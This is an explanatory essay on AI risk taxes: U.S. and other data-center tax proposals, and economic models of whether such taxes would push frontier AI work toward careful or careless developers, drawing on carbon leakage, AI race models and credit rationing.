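# Do taxes on AI risk shift frontier work toward less cautious developers?

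## What is an AI risk tax, and who would pay it?

An AI risk tax is a charge on AI development or deployment meant to make developers pay for the expected harm they impose on others. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The idea comes from pollution taxes. A company that trains a very capable model keeps the profit if the model sells, but people who never bought it share the damage if something goes wrong. Someone might use the model to attack a hospital network or design a pathogen, or the model might escape human control. Taxing the company for these risks would slow the riskiest work.

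Whether the tax would also make the world safer depends partly on which developers continue frontier work, the development of models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some developers are more cautious than others, meaning they cause less expected harm to others per unit of frontier work. A tax could therefore change the mix of developers as well as the amount of work.

Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning that an activity imposes it on third parties without compensating them and market prices do not reflect it. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could correct the problem, and factory smoke was one of his examples. A tax equal to the harm imposed on others is now called a Pigouvian tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University survey of ways governments might tax AI, counts catastrophic risk from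 frontier development among these externalities.

Suppose a developer expects $100 million in profit from a new model, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $300 billion in damage to other people. The expected harm is $300 million. Without a tax, the developer builds the model, and society is $200 million worse off in expectation. With a tax equal to the expected harm, the developer drops the project. Suppose also that $40 million of safeguards would cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000. The expected harm and the tax would both fall to $30 million, so the developer could build the safer model and still expect $30 million in profit. Without the tax, the safeguards would cost the developer $40 million and earn it nothing.

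This calculation requires knowing the 1 in 1,000 figure, and nobody does. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of a frontier catastrophe as "inherently speculative". A government would have to tax something it can measure instead, such as computing. If it charges $50 million for the computing that goes into the model, with or without safeguards, a developer that skips the safeguards keeps $50 million and one that buys them keeps $10 million. The tax raises money, but skipping the safeguards is still more profitable, so the expected harm remains $300 million.

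### Five possible tax bases

The quantity on which a government charges the tax is the tax base, and the choice of base largely settles who writes the check.

One possible tax base is compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train, test and run models. If the law taxes purchases of computing time, the developer that rents the time owes the tax, though the cloud company would probably collect it and pass it on to the government, as a shop does with sales tax. Faivre and Cen see a gap in this tax, because a large firm that runs its own data centers can avoid buying computing time and so owe nothing. A charge on each hour of use, including a firm's use of its own machines, would close the gap, and the owner of the machines would pay it.

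A tax on revenue falls on whoever sells the model or the service. It is simple to collect from a company with customers, but it raises nothing from a laboratory still training its first product, or from a group that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or modify. According to Faivre and Cen, a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, similarly covers the use of models but misses most of the training behind them.

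The data center operator would pay an electricity tax. Utilities already meter the power, and the tax would cover both training and everyday use of AI models. But the operator may only lease space to tenants and have no control over what they train, and meter readings don't show whether the power went to a frontier training run or to video streaming.

The developer that trains or releases a model would pay a per-model fee. Models are hard to count when one company takes another's model and trains it a little further for a special purpose, because it is unclear whether that company is a developer and whether the result is a new model. Faivre and Cen raise the first question and find no definition that firms could not game. A flat fee also takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's.

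The last option is to tax developers at a rate based on a regulator's or auditor's estimate of the expected harm. Of the five bases, only this one directly rewards the safeguards in the example above, but it is also the one governments are least equipped to administer. Faivre and Cen discuss a milder version, lower taxes for systems that pass safety benchmarks, and warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

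The company that owes the tax may not bear its cost. A data center operator can raise its prices, the developer renting from it can raise its own, and a subscriber ends up paying. Economists use "incidence" to describe who ultimately bears a tax. Passing on some of the cost is welcome in a corrective tax, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. But it also means a developer can bear a tax it doesn't owe, so a law aimed at Amazon or Microsoft can raise costs for a startup that rents their machines. Most designs also include a threshold size below which a developer owes no tax, which gives firms some reason to stay under it.

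Faivre and Cen describe two purposes for a tax besides correcting behavior: redistributing the gains and costs of AI, and funding the public agencies that would oversee it. They think the purpose should guide the choice of tax base. The case for a tax as a correction is stronger when its base is closer to the harmful activity, while a base closer to profits is better suited to redistribution. For the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxes on windfall or excess profits, which would reach the firms that gain most, but they concede that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. Their survey favors taxing AI but does not work out a charge on catastrophic risk.

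### What legislators have proposed

The most drastic proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill whose text Senator Bernie Sanders released in June 2026. It covers companies whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million a year. Its definition of AI includes data centers, computing hardware, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, a hostile account, lists Nvidia, Tesla, Waymo and Dell among the companies that would owe.

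The $200 million figure determines only who pays. The tax is paid in shares. Each company must issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would give the Treasury another 100 million. Later share issues trigger the same tax again. The company pays no cash, and a training run costs the same as before, but existing owners keep half of what the run earns, and raising money from new investors becomes more expensive.

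Sen. Bernie Sanders's aim is to share wealth, on the principle that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth," as his office put it in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His bill also makes public safety one of the goals of a public commission, which would vote the Treasury's shares and place directors on company boards. The commission could change how a company behaves, but through control of the company rather than the size of its tax. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) rated passage unlikely while Republicans controlled Congress.

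Senator Ron Wyden's plan is less sweeping and has better prospects. In August 2026, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) outlined a tax on data center operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". Wyden released draft legislation on October 23, which the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) presented as a way to fund help for workers whom AI displaces. The draft would also end several tax breaks for data centers. It does not specify the rate, but data centers that serve hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing operations, would pay a higher one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

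The white paper has no single size threshold. It would exempt small local operators that do not sell to a hyperscaler, along with small corporate IT departments. A company that trains models in its own data center has no sale to tax, so for the largest companies the staff would calculate minimum receipts as the cost of running the center plus a markup, and tax that amount if it exceeded actual receipts. As an illustration, the staff define the largest companies as those with more than $25 billion in data center assets or at least $2 billion a year in spending on data center services. The paper leaves open how to treat data centers abroad that serve American customers.

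A tax on gross receipts takes a larger share of profit than its rate suggests because, as the Tax Foundation explains, it allows no deduction for business expenses. Under a 3% tax, an operator with $1 billion in sales and $900 million in costs would pay $30 million, or 30% of its profit. An operator with the same sales would owe the same amount even if it were losing money. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that Wyden's tax could push the total tax on data centers above 100% of profits in some parts of the country. That estimate comes from an opponent, and Wyden's tax has no specified rate, but a tax on gross receipts can exceed profit. According to Mayer Brown, Senator Ruben Gallego's policy paper proposes a 10% tax on data center gross revenue, which would take all $100 million of the profitable operator's profit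 unless it could raise its prices. Mayer Brown's summary gives no threshold for Gallego's tax and no use for the money.

Other plans would tax electricity use. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Elizabeth Warren called in *Time* magazine for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, on the principle that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Warren wants to offset rising household electricity costs and spread the gains from AI, but she has not named a rate or a threshold. Representative Salinas also introduced an electricity tax in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026).

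Virginia's 2026 budget created a tax on data center electricity, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the first such excise in the nation, but kept the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The state expects the tax to raise about $600 million a year, roughly a third of the $1.9 billion that the exemption costs it, according to Augusta Free Press' *Spanberger takes a victory lap on her dubious win on data centers*.

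According to Mondaq, Alberta plans to charge data centers that draw 75 megawatts or more from the provincial grid a 2% levy on their computer hardware from December 31, 2026. They can credit the whole amount against provincial corporate income tax, so an operator with enough taxable profit pays nothing extra, while one without profits bears the full cost. The province wants revenue before the new data centers turn a profit, and it wants to keep attracting them.

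| Proposal | Main purpose | Tax base | Rate | Threshold | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Share AI wealth | Company equity | 50%, in new shares | $200 million in yearly AI gross receipts | AI, hardware and robotics companies |
| Wyden draft | Aid for displaced workers | Data center gross receipts | Undecided; low single digits in the white paper | No single figure; small operators exempt | Data center operators |
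| Gallego paper | Not reported | Data center gross revenue | 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Warren proposal | Household power bills, redistribution | Data center energy use | Not given; rises with size | Not given | AI companies, through their data centers |
| Alberta levy | Early revenue | Computer hardware | 2%, creditable | 75 megawatts, grid-connected | Data center operators |

Congress may act on some of these proposals in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee. Mayer Brown's lawyers think a standalone data center tax is unlikely to pass but could be included in a larger bill that Congress has to enact. The law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) suggests that Congress may first target the existing tax breaks, on which Republicans have their own bills. President Trump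 has threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers abroad, but has given no details (AP, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

None of these is an AI risk tax as defined at the start. They aim at revenue, redistribution or energy costs, and none of them reduces a developer's tax if its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe. AI risk taxes largely do not exist yet. The existing proposals still matter because a levy on data centers raises the cost of frontier work whatever its sponsors intend, and a future risk tax would probably use one of the same tax bases. There are two rival claims about how such a tax would affect the mix of developers.

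One concern is that the tax would fall mainly on developers that comply with the law and invest in safety. As they cut back, frontier work would move to startups, open-weight projects, foreign developers and firms below the tax threshold, all of which take less care.

The second is that the tax would first stop entrants for whom frontier work is barely profitable even without it. These developers have the least capital and take the least care, so the remaining work would be done by more careful developers.

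## When can a tax reduce frontier work and still raise total risk?

Both claims are about total risk, the expected harm that all developers together impose on others. In the simplest case it is a sum. Multiply each developer's frontier work by the harm it causes per unit of work, then add the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w is the amount of work a developer does and r is the risk per unit of that work, so a cautious developer has a low r. The unit could be an amount of compute or a gain in capability, as long as it is the same for every developer.

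A tax can change R by changing the total amount of work, each developer's share of it, or the risk per unit of work. Environmental economists split changes in pollution the same way, into scale, composition and technique effects. A country's factories can pollute less because they produce less, because furniture makers grow while steel mills shrink, or because the steel mills install filters.

Suppose a careful developer causes $1 million in expected harm per unit of work and a careless one causes $5 million. The careful developer starts with 30 units of work and the careless one with 10. A tax makes the careful developer cut 10 units, and the careless developer, which does not pay it, adds 3.

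| | Work before | Work after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 30 units | 20 units | $30 million | $20 million |
| Careless developer | 10 units | 13 units | $50 million | $65 million |
| Total | 40 units | 33 units | $80 million | $85 million |

Work falls by 7 units, but risk rises by $5 million. At the old average risk of $2 million per unit, the drop in work alone would have cut risk by $14 million, which is the scale effect. But the careless developer's share of the work rises from 25% to 39%, and this composition effect adds $19 million. The technique effect is zero because neither developer changes how carefully it works.

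### Break-even leakage

Leakage is the frontier work that untaxed developers add for each unit that taxed developers give up. In the example, untaxed developers add 3 units when taxed developers give up 10, so leakage is 30%. Faivre and Cen list leakage as one of the pitfalls of taxing AI.

Whether 30% is too much depends on the gap in caution. If the careful developer gives up x units, it removes x times its own risk per unit. With leakage of L, the careless developer adds L times x units, each at a higher risk. The x cancels, and total risk rises when

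L > (careful developer's risk per unit) ÷ (careless developer's risk per unit)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 5, so break-even leakage is 20%. If the careless developer added 2 units instead of 3, it would add $10 million of risk, the same amount the careful developer removed.

The smaller the gap in caution between the two developers, the more leakage it takes for the tax to raise total risk. If the careless developer is twice as dangerous per unit of work, the tax reduces risk until leakage passes 50%. If it is ten times as dangerous, 10% leakage cancels the benefit. If the two are equally careful, the tax raises risk only if leakage exceeds 100%, which means the total amount of frontier work increases.

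By the same arithmetic, a tax that stops the careless developer first can cut risk sharply. If the careless developer quits and the careful one takes over all 10 of its units, total risk falls from $80 million to $40 million, even though the total amount of work stays the same. Risk would rise only if the careful developer added more than 5 units for every unit the careless one gave up.

Research on carbon pricing has a similar condition. In *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, Ritz (2009) derived a formula for an industry in which only some firms pay for their emissions. If the paying firms cannot reduce their emissions per unit of output, the formula is the share of their lost output that other firms pick up, multiplied by the other firms' emissions per unit of output relative to theirs. Total emissions rise when this product exceeds one, which is the break-even condition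 above with emissions in place of risk.

When taxed firms produce less, the market price rises and untaxed firms sell more. In Ritz's analysis, if the firms make identical products and each decides how much to produce given what the others produce, untaxed firms typically pick up at least half of the lost output, which would be far above 20%. But leakage is much lower when products differ strongly, and most of the carbon leakage estimates he cites are between 5% and 40%. AI developers compete to be first as well as to sell, so a result about steel or cement gives only a rough idea of what to expect.

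### When developers change how carefully they work

The break-even condition assumes that the tax doesn't change how careful either developer is. Ritz's full formula drops this assumption for the taxed firms, which may reduce their harm per unit to lower their tax bill. In the AI example, the careful developer still does 20 units of work after the tax. If it also cut its risk per unit by a quarter, to $750,000, total risk would fall by $5 million, cancelling the increase caused by the tax. A tax based on expected harm would reward this cut, but a flat charge on compute would not.

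A tax could also make a developer less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other and repeatedly chose whether to develop unsafely, which was faster and paid better but exposed them to a private risk. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both players had done so. Unsafe choices were frequent even when the maximum private risk was 90%.

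If frontier developers behave similarly, a careful developer that loses its lead because of a tax may also become less cautious. If its risk per unit rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, its remaining 20 units would add $10 million in risk, twice the net increase in the table. The experiment supports the direction of this effect but not its size, because participants in a stylized game have no safety team, no regulator and no reputation to protect.

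Working more slowly can also change the risk per unit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Some of the danger comes from training each stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and the rest builds up each month that dangerous models are in use. Slower work gives safety research more time before each new capability arrives, but it also lengthens the dangerous period.

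With Gan's illustrative numbers, each month of safety research cuts the remaining danger by about 8%, and slowing down reduces the overall chance of catastrophe. But he also describes a case in which slowing down increases that chance. If all the danger comes from having the models in use, and each capability level is equally dangerous, delay adds exposure and brings little benefit. A tax could then slow frontier work and raise total risk without any leakage, even if there were only one developer. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the period does.

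### If nobody expands

Now suppose the careful developer is more sensitive to the tax. It gives up 10 units as before, but the careless developer stays at 10 units and neither changes its methods. Average risk rises from $2 million to about $2.3 million per unit because a larger share of the remaining work is careless, but total risk falls from $80 million to $70 million.

When developers' harms add up, a tax can raise total risk only if some developer does more frontier work or takes less care. Otherwise, each developer's harm falls or stays the same, so the total cannot rise. This holds for any number of developers. Showing that a tax falls hardest on careful developers is therefore not enough to show that it raises total risk.

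The result also does not depend on harms adding up exactly. Two developers cannot each cause the same final catastrophe, so adding their probabilities slightly overstates the total risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead gives each developer an independent chance of causing a disaster and multiplies the chances that each one does not. If one developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and another has a 25% chance, the probability of avoiding disaster is 0.95 × 0.75, or 71.25%. The risk of disaster is 28.75%, a little less than the 30% given by addition. Reducing either developer's chance still reduces the total.

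Rivals might also respond to one developer's slowdown by slowing down themselves. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab and destroys what every lab stands to gain, so the hazards of all the labs add up. When one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow down part of the way, so leakage is negative. But Gan cautions that their response depends on how the race rewards the winner, and the labs in his model slow down by choice, not because of a tax. They are also equally careful, so the model doesn't cover a rival that ignores the danger.

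### When only the winner can cause the disaster

The argument that risk can't rise unless someone expands or takes less care breaks down if only the developer that wins the race can cause the disaster. Jensen and colleagues consider this possibility as an alternative to independent risks. Each developer has some level of performance, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance combined. Total risk is then an average of what would happen under each possible winner, weighted by each one's chance of winning:

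Risk = (chance that A wins × risk if A wins) + (chance that B wins × risk if B wins)

Suppose a careful developer has a performance of 60 and would cause a disaster 5% of the time if it won. A careless one has a performance of 40 and would cause a disaster 25% of the time. The careful developer has a 60% chance of winning, so the risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25%, or 13%.

A tax now reduces the careful developer's performance to 40 and leaves the careless developer's unchanged, so total performance falls from 100 to 80. Each developer has an even chance of winning, and the risk rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25%, or 15%, even though neither developer expands or becomes less careful.

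The same tax would have lowered total risk if each developer could cause a disaster whether or not it won. If the careful developer's 5% chance of disaster shrinks in proportion to its performance, to about 3.3%, the combined risk falls from 28.75% to 27.5%.

In a race of this kind, risk depends on each developer's share of the work, not the total amount, so leakage doesn't show whether a tax raises or lowers risk. If the tax reduced the careful developer's work from 60 to 40 and the careless one's from 40 to 30, risk would rise from 13% to 13.6% even though both had cut back. If it shrank both by the same percentage, risk would stay at 13%. If it halved the careless developer's work without affecting the careful one's, risk would fall to 10%. Each developer's sensitivity to the tax therefore determines whether the tax raises or lowers total risk, whereas it affected only average risk when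 harms added up.

The calculation assumes that somebody always wins, that the timing doesn't matter, and that the winner is as careful as it would have been without the tax. Each assumption could fail. A slower race might give safety researchers time to lower both the 5% and the 25%, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, developers change how they divide computing between performance and safety when the price of computing changes. Counting only the winner's risk seems most plausible if the disaster requires a system so powerful that building it ends the race before anyone else can build one. It works poorly for harms that could happen before anyone wins, such as an attacker using a model to disable a hospital network.

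### When the first developer to arrive does most of the harm

A third way of adding up risk came from an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Sammet and Wale had proposed a tax on training data in a report for a hackathon on AI governance. Developers would pay according to the size of their model and the amount of data used to train it, with small models exempt. As an example, they calculated the rate at which the tax for training ChatGPT would be $1 billion, by their estimate 200 times the cost of the training run.

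In a comment on the proposal, James Lester argued that the first company to train a new generation of model advances the frontier and exposes the world to a new danger, while each company that later builds a similar or weaker model adds somewhat less risk. He contrasted this with carbon emissions, where a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so it makes sense to charge them all at the same rate. He thought that once GPT-5 was out, charging $1 billion to train something like the original ChatGPT would not affect the risk of an existential catastrophe.

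Lester suggested tying the tax to the state of the art. For example, a model with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one would owe a tax that rose with its size above that threshold. But he doubted that a tax was the right instrument, because he thought probably fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of winning the race. He preferred requiring those firms to get permission from an international body. He also said his objection rested on the intuition that a model's danger depends mainly on its size relative to the frontier, which he might revise.

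If Lester is right, break-even leakage depends on how far each developer is from the frontier as well as on their methods. Suppose the careless developer in the earlier example is slightly behind the frontier, and that this halves the harm it does, from $5 million to $2.5 million per unit. Break-even leakage then rises from 20% to 40%. The careful developer's cutback removes $10 million of risk and the careless developer's 3 extra units add $7.5 million, so the tax now lowers total risk. For a developer far behind the frontier, the added risk could be close to zero.

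In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a formal model in which a tax can reduce frontier work and still raise total risk. Two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness rises at a steady rate. The chance of disaster at any moment depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and is zero if that firm is below it. The other firm can therefore double its capabilities without adding any danger directly, as long as it remains behind.

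But the follower affects what the leader does. In one equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. The follower races the whole time, and if it catches up while both are far above the threshold, both may start racing again. Slowing the follower could therefore lengthen the leader's pause, though the leader also considers the follower when deciding how far to go before pausing. In another equilibrium, both firms always race at full speed. When the danger is low enough, this is the only one of the two that is a Markov equilibrium, meaning one in which firms respond only to current positions. Sufficiently high danger rules it out.

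Whether a follower adds so little risk depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger is that the world is unprepared for a new capability, the first developer to reach it matters most, and defenses are further along when others follow. If the danger is that a developer loses control of a system during training, every developer that trains such a system runs that risk again, and Gan's assumption that hazards add up is the better one. Lester's argument also fits misuse poorly. If the leading model refuses to help a criminal, he may get what he needs from a weaker model without safeguards, so a careless developer can do considerable harm even when it is well behind the frontier.

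Even when danger comes mainly from new capabilities, the follower adds little risk only while it is behind. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are equally dangerous at any given level of capability, so the risk doesn't depend on which one leads. It would if one firm were less cautious than the other. If a tax slowed a careful leader so much that a careless follower overtook it, the follower would reach new capabilities first. In the example, the follower's risk would rise from $2.5 million back to $5 million per unit, and the careful developer's work would now contribute less to the risk. Break-even leakage would therefore fall back to 20% or lower.

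## Which developers would a tax stop first, the careful or the careless?

Two developers can owe the same tax and react differently, because one expects to make a fortune and the other barely expects to break even. Economists describe the choice with a participation rule, which sets what a firm expects to gain by going on against what it expects to lose. For frontier work, the rule has to include the developer's own view of the danger. A developer stays if

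(1 − p) × V > p × L + C + T

V is the prize, which is what the developer expects to earn before costs if there is no disaster, allowing for the chance that a rival beats it. p is the developer's own estimate of the probability of disaster, and L is the loss from a disaster that the developer takes into account, whether because of lawsuits, a ruined business or concern for the victims. C is the cost of the work and T is the tax. The developer's margin is how far the left side exceeds the right before the tax, and the developer leaves if the tax exceeds that margin.

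The rule does not include the true expected harm to others, so a developer can be very dangerous and still have a wide margin if it thinks a disaster is unlikely or wouldn't have to pay for one.

### Why careful developers might leave first

Suppose two firms each spend $70 million to pursue a prize of $100 million, which a disaster would wipe out. The careful firm thinks the chance of disaster is 10% and that a disaster would add a loss of $100 million. That reduces its expected prize to $90 million and adds an expected loss of $10 million, so its margin is $10 million. The careless firm puts the chance at 1% and counts no loss beyond the prize, which leaves it a margin of $29 million. A tax of $15 million on each firm would stop only the careful one.

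The careful firm's margin is $19 million smaller than the careless firm's. Of that gap, $9 million comes from its higher estimate of the risk and $10 million from the loss it counts.

A formal model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) has the same implication. In the model, a developer can charge users up to a certain price and bears some share of the harm its product does. Under a flat tax on each license, it withdraws the product if the harm it expects to bear is at least as large as the price minus the tax. If two developers have equally valuable products, the one that expects more harm therefore withdraws at a lower tax. But if developers bear none of the harm, their beliefs about it don't affect their decisions, so optimists and pessimists withdraw at the same tax.

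The careful firm might be less pessimistic about its own models, though, because it spends money on safety and expects the spending to work. If its safeguards lower its estimate of the risk from 10% to 4%, its margin rises from $10 million to $22 million, minus the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards costing less than $12 million would therefore make the firm more likely to survive a tax, though its margin would still be smaller than the careless firm's.

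A careful developer might also consider what happens after it leaves. If the $100 million loss it counts reflects concern for the victims, it suffers that loss no matter who causes the disaster. Suppose it believes that a careless rival would take its place and the risk would then be 15%. Leaving would carry an expected loss of $15 million, which raises its margin for staying from $10 million to $25 million, so it would pay the $15 million tax and carry on. This reasoning is convenient for any developer that wants to stay, and the belief behind it could easily be wrong. But the rule depends on what developers believe, and a careful developer that believes this is hard to drive out with a tax.

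A tax on all compute would charge the careful firm more for the same progress, because it also taxes the compute used for safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous behavior. If each firm uses 100 units of compute and the tax is $10 a unit, both pay $1,000, but the careful firm has less compute left for making progress because it uses more on safety.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
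| Compute for safety work | 25 units | 5 units |
| Compute for capability work | 75 units | 95 units |
| Tax | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tax per unit of capability work | $13.30 | $10.50 |

The careful firm pays about 27% more tax for each unit of work that makes its models more capable. This difference comes entirely from the assumed split between safety and capability work. If the careful firm used 10 units for safety instead of 25, it would pay only about 6% more. The split is also hard to observe, because some training makes a model both safer and more useful. A law could exempt safety work if auditors were able to identify it.

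The tax adds $10 a unit to both safety work and capability work, so it doesn't make safety work more expensive relative to capability work. But a firm with a fixed budget has to cut something, and safety work is tempting to cut if it brings in no revenue.

### Why careless entrants might leave first

If the careless firm's prize were $75 million and nothing else changed, its 1% risk would reduce the prize's expected value to $74.25 million, leaving $4.25 million after costs. A $5 million tax would then make the careless firm drop out, while the careful firm would stay in with $5 million to spare.

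| Developer | Prize | Believed risk | Counted loss | Margin before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100 million | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Careless, same prize | $100 million | 1% | None | $29 million |
| Careless, smaller prize | $75 million | 1% | None | $4.25 million |

The careful firm leaves first if the careless firm's prize is above about $81 million. Otherwise, the careless firm does. Taxing safety compute lowers this threshold only slightly, to about $79 million if the careful firm's tax bill is 27% larger than its rival's. In these examples, the expected prize affects which firm leaves first much more than the tax on safety work does.

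The argument that a tax stops careless entrants first holds only if they expect a prize roughly a fifth smaller than the careful firm's. This is plausible because a newcomer has fewer customers, less experience and a smaller chance of reaching the frontier, and a hospital or bank may refuse to buy from a developer that cannot show its models are safe.

Carelessness can also increase what a firm earns. In the compute example, the careless firm does 95 units of capability work with the same computing that gives the careful firm 75, and the extra 20 units are worth money if speed wins customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A firm that releases before its rival gets a larger share of the market. Both firms may release early even if they would jointly earn more by waiting. This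 is more likely when the advantage of being first is larger, and when the two systems are similar, so that if one is safe the other probably is too.

Newcomers may also be careless because they have less to lose. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model by Callander and Li in which established firms profit from the status quo and so want only innovations that improve on it. Entrants get nothing from the status quo and push for approval whenever they would profit from it. This supports the claim that entrants take less care, but not the claim that a tax would stop them first. A firm with nothing to lose has a smaller L and therefore a wider margin, so a tax would stop entrants first only if their smaller prize outweighed this advantage.

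A developer's prize can also change when a rival leaves. If the $15 million tax removes the careful firm and the careless firm's prize then rises from $100 million to $120 million, the careless firm's margin after the tax rises from $14 million to about $34 million. The careful firm can benefit in the same way. If the entrant with the $75 million prize leaves first and the careful firm's prize rises to $110 million, the careful firm's margin after the $5 million tax rises from $5 million to $14 million. The starting rate matters because whichever developer survives it becomes harder to drive out with a later increase.

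A developer can also delay its release. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits can learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe, so each may wait for the other to take the risk. A careful developer that stops releasing models after a tax may therefore be postponing its entry rather than abandoning frontier work.

### The same dispute about borrowers

Economists have argued for decades about a similar question: which borrowers stop asking for loans when a bank raises its interest rate? *The Causes and Consequences of the Dependence of Quality on Price* (Stiglitz, 1987) opens with Adam Smith's warning that if the legal interest rate were very high, most of the money would go to "prodigals" and speculators, because sober people would not pay it.

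Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) proved this for a model of bank lending in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*. The bank knows the average return on each project but can't tell which ones are risky. A borrower whose project fails repays only what it can, so it keeps the gains from a gamble while the bank bears much of the loss. Among projects with the same average return, the riskiest are therefore the most profitable for the borrower. As the interest rate rises, the safest borrowers drop out first. If there are only two groups of borrowers, a slight increase above the highest rate the safe group will accept makes all of that group withdraw at once.

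de Meza and Webb (1987), in *Too much investment*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their bank knows how much each project will pay if it succeeds but not how likely it is to succeed. Here a risky project is simply a worse one. Too many projects get funding, and raising the interest rate above its market level corrects the excess.

Boadway and Keen (2004), in *Financing New Investments under Asymmetric Information*, derive both results from one participation rule. An entrepreneur borrows if the chance of success, multiplied by what he would keep after repaying the loan, exceeds what he could earn doing something else. In the following example, the loan is $100, another job pays $30, and a failed project pays nothing.

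| Project | Chance of success | Payoff if it succeeds | Expected profit at 10% interest | Expected profit at 20% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same average return* | | | | |
| Safe | 80% | $150 | $32 | $24, leaves |
| Risky | 40% | $300 | $76 | $72, stays |
| *Same payoff if successful* | | | | |
| Safe | 80% | $190 | $64 | $56, stays |
| Risky | 40% | $190 | $32 | $28, leaves |

The risky borrower in the first pair makes up for frequent failure with a payoff twice as large, but the one in the second pair has no such compensation. In AI, the first pair resembles a developer that cuts corners for a shot at a much bigger prize. The second resembles a case where all developers pursue the same market and the careless ones are less likely to capture it. Stiglitz and Weiss's disagreement with de Meza and Webb therefore comes down to whether the careless firm's prize is above or below $81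 million.

Neither special case has to describe the real world. In *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz 1995), entrepreneurs know more than their financiers about both the average return and the risk. Boadway and Keen also allow any mix of payoffs and chances of success. They find that when firms borrow, too much investment goes to projects that would pay a lot but probably fail, and too little to modest projects that would probably succeed. A single tax rate on every loan cannot generally correct both errors. The tax that would correct them falls as the chance of success rises and becomes a subsidy for the safest projects, so the government would need to learn how safe each project is. A government charging AI developers according to their risk would likewise need to learn how risky each developer is.

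The comparison with loans is imperfect in two ways that matter here. A borrower pays interest only if the project succeeds, so in the table the rise from 10% to 20% costs the safe borrower $8 on average and the risky one $4. A tax due in advance costs both the same, so it puts a smaller share of the burden on safe projects than higher interest does, although the same borrower would still leave first in each pair. Commercial failure is also different from disaster, since a startup that goes bankrupt may have harmed nobody and the most successful model on the market could cause a catastrophe.

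AI startups also raise much of their money by selling shares. Shareholders take part in both gains and losses, so if they finance a whole project, a gamble is worth no more to them than a safe investment with the same average return. According to de Meza and Webb, firms would choose to sell shares under the assumptions that Stiglitz and Weiss made. Selling shares removes much of the problem when the losses would fall on a bank, but not when they come from an AI disaster, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. The rest of the damage falls on people who own no shares, which puts the shareholders in the borrower's position and the public in the bank's.

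Developers choose how large a project to run as well as whether to run one. de Meza and Webb (1989), in *The role of interest rate taxes in credit markets with divisible projects*, consider projects that can be any size. When good and bad entrepreneurs borrow on the same terms and both might go bankrupt, their projects are too large, which they treat as a prima facie reason to tax borrowing. An AI tax could similarly shrink training runs at firms it doesn't drive out.

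### Firms that cannot pay for a disaster

Instead of taxing AI in advance, governments could make developers pay for whatever damage they cause. But a company can pay only as much as it has, and lawyers call a defendant without enough money "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the incentives this creates in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous work. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the coverage would be for damages it couldn't pay anyway.

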